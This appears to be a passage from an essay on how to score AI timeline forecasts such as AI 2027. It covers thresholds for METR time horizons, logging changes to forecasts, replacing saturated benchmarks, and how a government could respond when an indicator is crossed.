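A story built from likely steps also tends to run too fast. Suppose a scenario has five steps in sequence, and each has a 50 percent chance of taking three months, a 30 percent chance of taking six and a 20 percent chance of taking 12. A writer who always picks the most likely duration will finish the story in 15 months. But the average step takes 5.7 months, so the expected total is 28.5 months, and the chance that every step takes three months is only about 3 percent. If events take the expected time, the writer gets a pace of 53 percent despite having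 every probability right. A pace somewhat below 100 percent is therefore weak evidence that the writer misunderstood AI.

One wrong part of a forecast can also outweigh many right ones. The LessWrong discussion includes a retrospective on an earlier forecast by Cotra, who came close on how much companies would spend on AI and on the price of computing power. She assumed that training methods would become 30 percent more efficient each year, but according to the retrospective, the actual figure was 200 percent. An evenly weighted report card would have shown two passes and one fail, even though over five years the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243.

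### Keeping an indicator set usable

The team could have avoided several of these disputes by setting rules before it saw the results, starting with the thresholds. At the end of 2026 in *AI 2027*, the leading company is earning $55 billion a year, is valued at $2.5 trillion, and does AI research at 1.9 times its unaided speed. The threshold for the time horizon is less settled. The group's 2025 model implies about three working weeks (120 hours) at 80 percent success by then, while a path adapted to its newer model reaches about a working year (2,000 hours). These thresholds differ by a factor of 17, so a result between them would be a hit or a miss depending on which one a grader picked.

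Intermediate milestones are as useful as the final threshold. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's vague prediction a testable meaning and set out what would have to happen before 2027 for it to stay likely. Thresholds also need a final check against current data on the day of publication, because METR's measurements had reached the OECD's plateau before the OECD published it.

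A second rule is to log every change with its date, reason and old value. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) did part of this when it moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group also decided that its forecasts would assume AI advances as fast as is technically possible. It had been unclear whether they allowed for government intervention, and some of the forecasters had assumed they did not. A reader comparing dates from before and after such a change needs to know how much of the difference comes from new evidence about AI.

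The log should also keep failed measures. The group's largest error by August was on a survey of how much the public cares about AI, which showed no increase. The forecasters thought AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may be right, but the honest course is still to record the miss, add a better measure from that day on, and keep the old one in the average for the period it was meant to cover.

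Benchmarks eventually become saturated, so the indicator set also needs a rule for replacing them. The rule should specify the score at which the search for a successor begins, well before saturation, and require testers to run both benchmarks on the same models for a while. Converting a threshold from the old benchmark to the new one requires results from more than one model, because the ratio between scores can vary by model. When METR enlarged its task set, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11 percent. A threshold of 120 hours on the old tasks would become 186 hours by the first ratio and 133 by the second.

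The last rule concerns what happens when a threshold is crossed. Kokotajlo and Lifland's method ends with an instruction to adjust one's forecast faster or slower, without saying by how much. In August, Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier to take account of the 75 percent pace. A government needs to decide on actions as well, and to name who is responsible for them. An entry for one indicator might read:

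> By 31 December 2026, a model has an 80 percent time horizon of at least 120 working hours on METR's current tasks. A reviewer from outside the department records the result using the first reading METR publishes by 31 March 2027, with cheating counted as failure. If METR publishes none by then, the question is void. If METR changes its tasks first, the reviewer converts the threshold using at least five models tested on both sets. If the condition is met, the department has 30 days to review every plan that assumes people will write most software in 2028.

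The response should depend on how good the evidence is. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it fails either when superintelligence arrives in 2027 or when it takes longer. One way to plan for both cases is to take small, reversible steps after a first reading, such as demanding the redacted data behind it, and to reserve larger steps for a second reading from an independent source. Waiting for the second reading is risky, because if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, an indicator set with yearly reviews might get only one more chance to give a warning.
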